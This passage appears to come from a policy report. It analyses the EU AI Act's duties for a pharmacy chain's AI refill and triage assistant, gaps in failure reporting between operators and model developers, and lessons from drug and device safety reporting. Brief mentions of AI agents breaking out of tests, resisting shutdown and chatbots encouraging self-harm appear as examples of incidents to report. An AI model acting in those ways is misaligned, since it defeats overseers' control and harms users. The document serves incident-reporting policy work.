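A product can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be, or be a safety component of, a product such as a lift or medical device that already needs an outside safety assessment. It can also have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex III doesn't list ordering repeat prescriptions or answering questions from leaflets.

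The chain therefore has only light duties for its refill assistant. It has to make sure patients know they are dealing with an AI system. It also has to help its staff learn about AI, but since the Omnibus it no longer has to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

The Act doesn't require the chain to test the assistant, keep its conversations or count its mistakes. If the assistant orders the old, higher dose of ramipril and the patient faints and breaks a hip, the harm is bad enough to be a serious incident. But according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the reporting duties for AI systems bind only providers of high-risk ones. If the model poses systemic risk, its developer would have to report any serious incident it learned of, but the chain has no duty to tell the developer. Data protection law, pharmacy regulation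 or medical device law might require a report to someone else.

### The same assistant as a triage tool

The chain now lets patients describe their symptoms to the assistant, which sorts them by whether they need an ambulance, should see a pharmacist today or can wait. Annex III includes systems for emergency healthcare triage, so the product is high-risk.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system through an API to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it has not altered the system technically. One new paragraph in the system prompt could be enough to make the pharmacy chain a provider too.

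Article 9 then requires the chain to test the tool before launch, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the chain itself has set in advance. Article 15 requires it to state the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use. These are the Act's nearest equivalents to a failure rate. If the chain decides that the tool may miss at most one emergency in 1,000, then by the rule of three it would need 3,000 test emergencies without a miss to show this with 95% confidence. If only 2% of conversations are emergencies, a random sample would need about 150,000 conversations to contain that many, so the chain would have to collect known emergencies instead.

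The chain also decides whether it has passed, because the Act lets the provider of a triage tool carry out the assessment itself, unless the tool is also a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body.

A provider can also argue that its tool isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a person's decision. The provider must document its reasoning before launch and register the tool in an EU database, and a national authority can overrule its assessment. An assistant that summarises symptoms for a nurse might qualify for this exemption, but one that decides who gets an ambulance almost certainly wouldn't.

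### What the model's developer owes the chain

When a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, tell the company, as the new provider, about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing. The Omnibus added these specifics and made breaches punishable by fines.

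The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Schnurr points out that nobody has settled what form this restriction should take, or whether the provider must also enforce it technically. A developer might also argue that the duty doesn't apply to it, because the duty covers providers of AI systems and it sold the chain only a model.

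Another paragraph of the same article requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider, setting out the information, access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added models to the list of things this covers, and general-purpose models under open licences are not exempt. The paragraph has no opt-out, but Schnurr considers it unclear whether a developer that has ruled out high-risk uses would still owe this help. If it does, the system's provider can ask what the developer knows about the model's failures with medical questions, information that Article 53 doesn't clearly entitle the provider to.

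### Who monitors the tool, and who hears about a failure

After launch, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data about its performance for as long as people use it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. The pharmacy chain has both sets of duties, so any reports it makes as a deployer to the provider would in effect go to itself.

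The division matters more if the chain licenses its tool to an independent pharmacy. Suppose the tool tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, and the patient has a heart attack. The pharmacy has to tell the chain first, and then the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. Under Article 73, the chain must report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened. That authority then has to notify the Commission. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives the chain's general deadline as 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, and two days for certain cases, such as disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline for a death is ten days.

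The table compares the two versions of the assistant.

| Question | Refill assistant | Emergency triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who must evaluate the model? | The developer | The developer |
| Who must test the product? | Nobody | The chain, against its own thresholds |
| Who must monitor its use? | Nobody | The chain, and any pharmacy that uses it |
| Who receives reports of serious incidents? | Nobody under the rules for AI systems | The national authority, then the Commission |
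| What must the developer be told? | Nothing | Nothing, unless the written agreement requires it |

Test results may apply less well to a product after its model is updated. Schnurr describes a vendor that replaces the model inside a high-risk recruitment tool with a newer one, noticeably changing the tool's accuracy. The vendor needs a new assessment if this is a "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether the change was planned for in the first assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to define their first assessment broadly. If the chain's assessment allowed for new snapshots within stated limits, the chain might not need to repeat the whole process each time, though it would learn little about a new snapshot from the 3,000 emergencies it had already tested.

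A system can also get worse when another system it relies on changes. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system sets its alarm levels from the scores. If the first vendor improves its scoring, the alarms may become less reliable, even though neither product has been substantially modified on its own. The hospital is best placed to notice because only it sees both systems.

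### When the duties start

The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the dates that matter to developers and operators.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
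| 2 August 2027 | Developers' duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the purposes in Annex III, including triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the chain launches its triage tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it could run the tool for years without the tests that a competitor launching a month later would need.

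It is less clear when incident reporting starts. The Omnibus postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most of their providers' duties, but it did not postpone Article 73, which covers incident reporting and applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, monitoring and reporting have applied since then to AI in some regulated products. But it is hard to see how a provider could owe a report on a high-risk system before the rules that make it high-risk apply, so December 2027 is the safer start date to assume for the triage tool.

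The Commission's first steps towards enforcement were the guidelines and the Code, which it assessed as adequate in August 2025. It could not fine developers for the first year, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Its officials can inspect premises, order access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems of this kind go to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The pharmacy chain didn't develop its model, so its national authority supervises the triage tool while the AI Office supervises the underlying model.

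### Where the failure data stops

Under the Act, model developers give operators information about their models. Information about failures goes from deployers to the system's provider and then to the authorities. Developers of systemic-risk models report incidents to the AI Office. The Act does not require the system's provider to tell the model's developer about a failure.

According to Schnurr, the Act "does not appear" to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. Developers often can't see the failures themselves either.

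Suppose three pharmacy chains in three countries build triage tools on the same model snapshot, and all three tools miss the same unusual signs of a heart attack. Each chain reports to its own authority, and the Commission receives three notifications. It could spot the common cause if the reports name the model. Finding such patterns early is one of the stated aims of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). But the Commission couldn't calculate a failure rate, because Article 73 doesn't require providers to report how many conversations their tools have handled. The article also leaves out mistakes that cause no serious harm, which are more common and would give earlier warning.

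The Act doesn't require anyone to estimate a failure rate across deployments. The thresholds in Article 9 apply to one system at a time, and the developer's evaluations under Article 55 apply to the model and its systemic risks. Each triage tool could pass its own tests without the three chains, the developer or the Commission knowing that the tools shared a weakness.

Two documents that the Commission has yet to write could narrow the gap without a new law, though using them would be voluntary. The Commission must publish a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which could include fields for the model snapshot and the number of uses. The AI Office may also draft model terms for the written agreements between high-risk providers and their suppliers, which could include a clause on reporting failures back to the supplier.

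American state laws don't fill the gap either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, binds companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish information about how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Neither is aimed at companies that only build products on someone else's model, so an American pharmacy chain would have no duties under them.

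### Should the law bind more operators?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with companies that modify models. Governments could regulate those companies directly, make the original developers limit the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

The main argument for regulating modifiers directly is that they can undo what the law requires of the developer, for instance when fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. Modifications can also make a model more capable. In the research Williams and colleagues cite, most of the techniques for improving a finished model raised its test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A threshold based on the computation an operator uses would miss these gains.

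One argument against regulating those who modify models is that there are many of them. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. They range from individuals to multinational companies, so one set of rules would suit few of them, and the cost would fall hardest on the smallest. Verified cases of harm from modified models were scarce when Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025, though they suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

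It can also be hard to tell when an operator has changed a system's purpose. Schnurr describes personnel staff who use a general assistant first to summarise applicants' CVs and then to compare them. Similarly, pharmacy branch staff might start asking the refill assistant which patients to call back first. Treating every such employer as the provider of a high-risk system would subject a great many companies to rules written for specialised products, but ignoring them would leave triage untested. Schnurr wants the Commission to clarify when a system's purpose has changed, and suggests it consider periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial change.

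Williams and colleagues would combine the requirements on developers that they expect to be necessary with guidance for everyone. They would reserve direct obligations for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those obligations might include testing for new dangerous capabilities or reporting risks and incidents.

Of these, reporting comes closest to filling the gap in the AI Act, though the proposal covers only companies that modify a model. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few models, one unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them. Finding that flaw requires comparing failures across the products. Reports that name the model snapshot and the number of uses would make this possible, and would cost an operator far less than a full assessment. But an operator can report only the failures it knows about. If the law required the chain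 to report wrong refills but not to look for them, it could comply without checking for any.

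## What can reporting systems for medicines and medical devices teach?

Drug regulators can notice that a medicine is linked to a particular harm without knowing how many people take it. To find out how often the harm happens, they also need records of people who took the medicine and were not harmed. Developers and operators of language models could copy both methods, but few operators have a duty to report failures, and nobody pools what they know.

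### How a drug's maker learns of harm

Most new medicines go on sale after trials in a few thousand people, which is too few to reveal rare side effects. Suppose a company tests a blood pressure drug on 3,000 people, and the drug causes a severe skin reaction in one patient in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that nobody in the trial has the reaction. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have it.

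Trial patients also tend to be healthier and take fewer other medicines than the people who get the drug later. Published accounts can leave out even harms seen in the trial. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, 27.1% of the trial articles in one assessment of six leading medical journals gave no information on severe adverse events.

Companies therefore depend on reports after launch. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects a reaction can tell the company or the regulator. In the US, these reports are mostly voluntary, but the company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days about any serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't already cover. In the EU, companies have 15 days to report serious reactions and 90 days to report others. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The reporter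 doesn't have to prove the medicine was the cause.

The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization (WHO) each pool reports of suspected side effects in a database. A doctor who sees one strange rash in a whole career can't conclude much from it, but 30 similar reports from 30 doctors may justify an investigation.

### Devices and the hospital in the middle

The rules for medical devices match AI products more closely, because a hospital stands between the manufacturer and the patient, much as the pharmacy chain stands between the developer and the patients. In the US, a hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a serious injury has ten working days to tell the manufacturer. If the patient died, it must tell the FDA too. The manufacturer then normally has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm. It must also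 report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again.

Under a similar rule for AI, the pharmacy chain would have to tell the model's developer about a patient who fainted and broke a hip after the assistant ordered an outdated dose.

European device makers also have to look for problems. EU law requires them to plan how they will collect clinical data after sale, for example by following a group of patients or using a registry that records every operation to fit a certain implant. A registry gives a failure rate because it includes the implants that never failed. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker's periodic safety report must include the number sold, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. The AI Act's incident reports have no equivalent figure for how often a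 system is used.

### Finding a signal without a denominator

A database of drug reports has almost no records of people who took a medicine without trouble. Analysts therefore compare the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix about all the others, usually using the proportional reporting ratio.

Suppose a public body collected failure reports about language models, and that its database held these numbers:

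| | Reports of wrong doses | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | 20 (a) | 80 (b) | 100 |
| All other snapshots | 50 (c) | 950 (d) | 1,000 |

The ratio is:

[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/100) / (50/1,000) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

Wrong doses make up four times as large a share of the reports about this snapshot as of the reports about the others. With so few reports, some of the difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval is:

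exp(ln 4 ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a+b) + 1/c − 1/(c+d)))

This gives an interval from about 2.5 to 6.4. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if it has at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, an interval whose lower end is above 1, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The snapshot meets all four criteria. Its chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, is about 34.

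According to *A simple method for exploring adverse drug events*, the UK regulator uses this ratio and the Dutch centre uses a similar one based on odds. The WHO and the FDA use Bayesian methods, which pull a ratio based on very few reports back towards 1.

### Why a ratio of 4 is not four times the risk

The ratio is based only on complaints and does not account for how much each snapshot is used. Suppose the snapshot had handled 10 million conversations and all the others together 5 million. The snapshot would then have 2 reports of wrong doses per million conversations, and the others would have 10. Its ratio would be 4 even though its rate of such reports was a fifth of theirs.

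The ratio can also rise because a product has improved. If the developer fixed most of the snapshot's other faults, and total reports fell from 100 to 50 while dose reports stayed at 20, the ratio would double to 8. A snapshot that was ten times worse at everything could still have a ratio of 1, because each type of complaint could make up the same share of its reports as usual.

A ratio can also reflect who uses a product. Suppose half of the snapshot's reports come from pharmacies, but only a tenth of the reports about the others do:

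| Reports of wrong doses | The snapshot | All other snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| From pharmacies | 20 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| From other operators | 0 of 50 | 10 of 900 |
| Total | 20 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 |

Among pharmacies, 40% of reports concern wrong doses whichever snapshot they use, so the ratio is 1. The signal arose because the snapshot is popular with pharmacies. An analyst could discover this only if the reports recorded what kind of product each operator runs.

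A signal is therefore a reason to investigate further. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* states that such an analysis cannot estimate the real risk or show that a product caused the harm, because nobody knows how many people were exposed.

### Missing reports and sudden floods of them

Most adverse drug reactions never reach a reporting database. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with the reactions researchers found by monitoring patients. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

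The proportion of cases reported varies a great deal. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients. Thirty reports could therefore represent about 42 cases at the Australian rate, or 750 at the Canadian one.

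Under-reporting distorts the reporting ratio less than it distorts a simple count. If 94% of every kind of failure goes unreported, all four numbers in the table shrink by the same proportion and the ratio is still 4. The ratio becomes misleading when people report some failures more readily than others. A patient who receives the wrong tablets will probably complain, while one who gets a wrong answer about ibuprofen may never find out.

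Publicity also affects some kinds of report more than others. Suppose a newspaper reports that the snapshot gives wrong doses, and operators who had ignored such mistakes start reporting them. If dose reports about the snapshot triple from 20 to 60 while all other reports stay the same, the ratio rises from 4 to 8.6, though the model is no worse.

Even large increases are therefore hard to interpret. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that the number of serious drug reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. More dangerous prescribing or better reporting could explain the rise. Legal duties don't guarantee honest reports either. The same article describes documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of reactions they reported.

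A company can estimate how much reactions to its medicines are under-reported if it knows how much it sells. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) studied two eye medicines made by their employer. They compared the number of reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number found per 10,000 daily doses in a study that actively followed patients.

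An operator can do the same with conversations. The pharmacy chain compared patients' reports with its sampled logs and found that patients had reported one in five failures. A developer could use that figure to estimate total failures from the reports at a smaller pharmacy that doesn't sample its logs, but the drug studies suggest that reporting rates vary so much that the estimate would only be a rough guess.

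### Active surveillance in health records

The FDA no longer relies only on people to send reports. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* explains that a 2007 law required the agency to build a system that actively monitors for harm. That system, Sentinel, has run at full scale since 2016 and uses insurance claims, some of them linked to electronic health records.

Insurance claims include people who filled a prescription and had no reaction, so researchers can use them to calculate how often reactions occur. Voluntary reports can't provide these rates, however many are filed, because they leave those people out. Suppose 500,000 people take drug A and 500,000 similar people take drug B, and 100 people on drug A and 50 on drug B go to hospital with bleeding. The rates are 2 and 1 per 10,000, so drug A is linked to one more case per 10,000 people than drug B.

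According to the Sentinel Initiative, its system is currently collecting data on 138.7 million people and has records of 25.2 billion pharmacy dispensings. Its total of 541.5 million patient identifiers counts some people more than once, since a person who changes health plans may get a new identifier. More than 120 drug studies since 2016 have contributed to the FDA's regulatory actions or discussions, according to the initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

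Sentinel still misses a good deal. There is no insurance claim when a patient feels dizzy but doesn't see a doctor, or when someone buys ibuprofen at a supermarket.

Sentinel's structure may be more useful for AI than its statistics. The insurers and health systems that supply the data keep it and control access to it, and the FDA gets its answers through them. Similarly, as described earlier, an operator could run a grading program inside its own storage and send back only totals. If 50 pharmacy operators ran the same program on random samples of their conversations, a developer could estimate the failure rate across all of them without reading any patient's messages.

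But insurers already had standardised records because they need them to pay bills. The pharmacy chain has no such reason to record its assistant's mistakes in the same format as its competitors, so someone would have to give it one.

### How far the comparison holds

A box of ramipril is labelled with the drug's name, strength and batch number. Regulators have approved ramipril for particular conditions, and doctors can prescribe it for others, but people use tablets in only a few ways.

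A model is much harder to identify and describe than a medicine or device. A developer can change which model a general name refers to, as DeepSeek did ten times in 19 months. The operator's instructions, documents and tools can change the failure rate as much as a second medicine can change the effect of the first. Users can't see the system prompt, whereas a patient can usually tell a doctor what else they are taking. Because a model will attempt almost any task, nobody can list all its possible failures in advance.

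Drug safety staff also code reactions with a standard medical vocabulary, so that they can count reports from different countries together. AI incident reporting has several competing sets of categories. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the AI Incident Database hosts several of them and that nobody has applied any one to all its entries. They also note that when one model causes the same harm in many separate products, it is unclear whether that is one incident or many, a problem drug regulators rarely face.

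In some ways, a model is easier to investigate than a drug. A developer that has the complete request behind a wrong dose can send it to the same snapshot a thousand times, but nobody can give a patient the same tablet a thousand times to see how often a rash appears. If 30 of the answers are wrong, the failure rate on that request is about 3%. The developer can then test the next snapshot on the same request before release. A developer can measure this rate from one complaint within an afternoon, but it doesn't show how often patients send such requests.

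Reporting a language model's failures works only if the operator passes on everything the model received, including any leaflets the operator's software retrieved. That material may contain a patient's medical history and the operator's trade secrets.

### What an AI failure report would have to contain

Sidhu and colleagues offer their own reporting template. The table compares it with the information needed to investigate a failure and estimate its rate.

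| Information | Nearest equivalent for a medicine | Who has it | In the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and snapshot | Product and batch number | The operator, and the developer or host | Required |
| The operator's prompt, documents, tools and fine-tuning | The patient's other medicines | The operator | Optional, with a prompt for autonomy and tools |
| The failure | The reaction | Whoever noticed it | Optional |
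| The outcome | Recovery, hospital treatment or death | The user and the operator's staff | Required |
| Number of uses | Doses sold | The operator | Absent |

The template has a field for the number of users harmed, but none for the number who used the product. Instead of adding that number to every report, an operator such as the pharmacy chain could send one monthly total of conversations and orders for each snapshot. The developer could then divide the reported mistakes by these totals to get a minimum failure rate, and combine the figures across operators.

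The template lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and send a short first report with details to follow. Both features help a branch pharmacist who knows that the tablets were wrong but doesn't yet know why.

People will have to supply much of this information, because automated monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Yet Sidhu and colleagues found that only six of 11 AI companies clearly described a channel for reports in their published safety frameworks, though the other five may have channels that their frameworks don't mention.

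### When only trends are available

Researchers can still look at whether the rate of harm is rising without totals from operators. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm recorded in two periods from exposure, meaning the opportunities for that harm to occur. A bias that stays constant cancels out when the periods are compared. If recorded cases double while exposure quadruples, harm per use has halved, provided people report the same share of cases as before.

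Their example, chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, shows how rough the inputs are. A search of the AI Incident Database with a language model found two matching entries for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 for 2025, representing between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Most of the 12 were single cases or safety tests, but three combined many people's experiences, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Much of the apparent sharp rise in harm comes from what companies and professional bodies chose to publish that year.

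*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as a test case because, unusually, mandatory reports and the distance driven together give a reliable incident rate. For language models, the number of conversations or completed tasks could replace distance.

### Proposals for AI

Recent proposals mostly combine narrow mandatory reporting with broader voluntary reporting. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends mandatory reports for a tightly defined set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) would require reports from developers and invite them from downstream users.

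That division suits failures the developer can see, such as an agent breaking out of a test, but not the refill assistant's errors, because the developer would have the duty to report and would never learn about the wrong tablets. The rule for hospitals and devices puts the duty on the organisation that sees the injury.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries and favour several reporting channels, each aimed at people who know different things. In their pesticide example, farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and government agencies all contribute. They also want developers to accept reports directly from users, and note that some have no form for this and that existing forms don't always record what harm occurred.

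Wei and Heim also distinguish incidents, in which something harmful happened or nearly did, from flaws, which are weaknesses that could lead to an incident. An operator whose tests show that a snapshot confuses two strengths of a drug has a flaw to report, though no patient has been hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends handling specific weaknesses as computer security does, by first warning those in the supply chain who can fix them. For AI products, that would mean telling the developer first, then other operators using the same snapshot, then the public.

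Lawmakers have focused on more dramatic events. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* reported in September 2026 that the US had no general federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour. A bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents such as stolen weights or resistance to shutdown within seven days.

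The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes one of the few proposals that would also bind companies building on another company's model. The bill covers only contractors with at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts, and the incidents it lists are security incidents such as espionage and sabotage. Australia's government has agreed to consider mandatory notification, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. None of these proposals would alert the developer to a wrong refill.

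### Cost, secrecy, lawsuits and trivial reports

Governments pay part of the cost of reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that reviewing mandatory reports of cyberattacks in the US may cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it expects the benefits to be much greater. It considers the burden on companies small because they pay only when something goes wrong. That is true of filing reports, but an operator also has to find its failures. For the pharmacy chain, having staff read 300 conversations a week would cost far more than reporting the few that went wrong.

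Operators will also worry that a full report could reveal patients' health records or the system prompt, which competitors might copy. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered personal details from data that was supposedly anonymised. The California report suggests keeping individual reports confidential and letting agencies share anonymised findings. Drug databases do something similar, although a conversation usually reveals more about a person than a brief record of a side effect.

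Fear of lawsuits may be the greatest obstacle to reporting, since patients' lawyers could use an operator's report against the operator. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed both at learning from accidents and at punishing those responsible, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. US aviation separates the two by letting pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, can keep reporters anonymous and can offer some protection from liability. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should likewise separate AI incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators.

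Patients could still have a remedy under such protection. A law could stop courts from using the report as evidence but leave the chain's order records open to anyone who sues. Lawyers would still have to find the mistake themselves, but patients would be no worse off than they are now, when the chain may never look for it.

Too many reports can be as bad as too few. If 10,000 operators each reported ten trivial failures a week and each report took five minutes to review, the work would occupy about 200 people full time. With fewer reviewers, a report of a dangerous dosing error could sit in the queue for months. AI agents could add to the backlog. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that let agents file incident reports, and notes that someone would have to filter out the spurious ones.

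The FDA lets makers of many devices report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries instead of one at a time. Operators could summarize minor failures in the same way and report serious harm individually. Each summary would give the developer the number of failures of each kind, the number of conversations and the model snapshot. The summaries would take little time to review, and the number of conversations would provide the denominator for a failure rate, which most drug reports lack.
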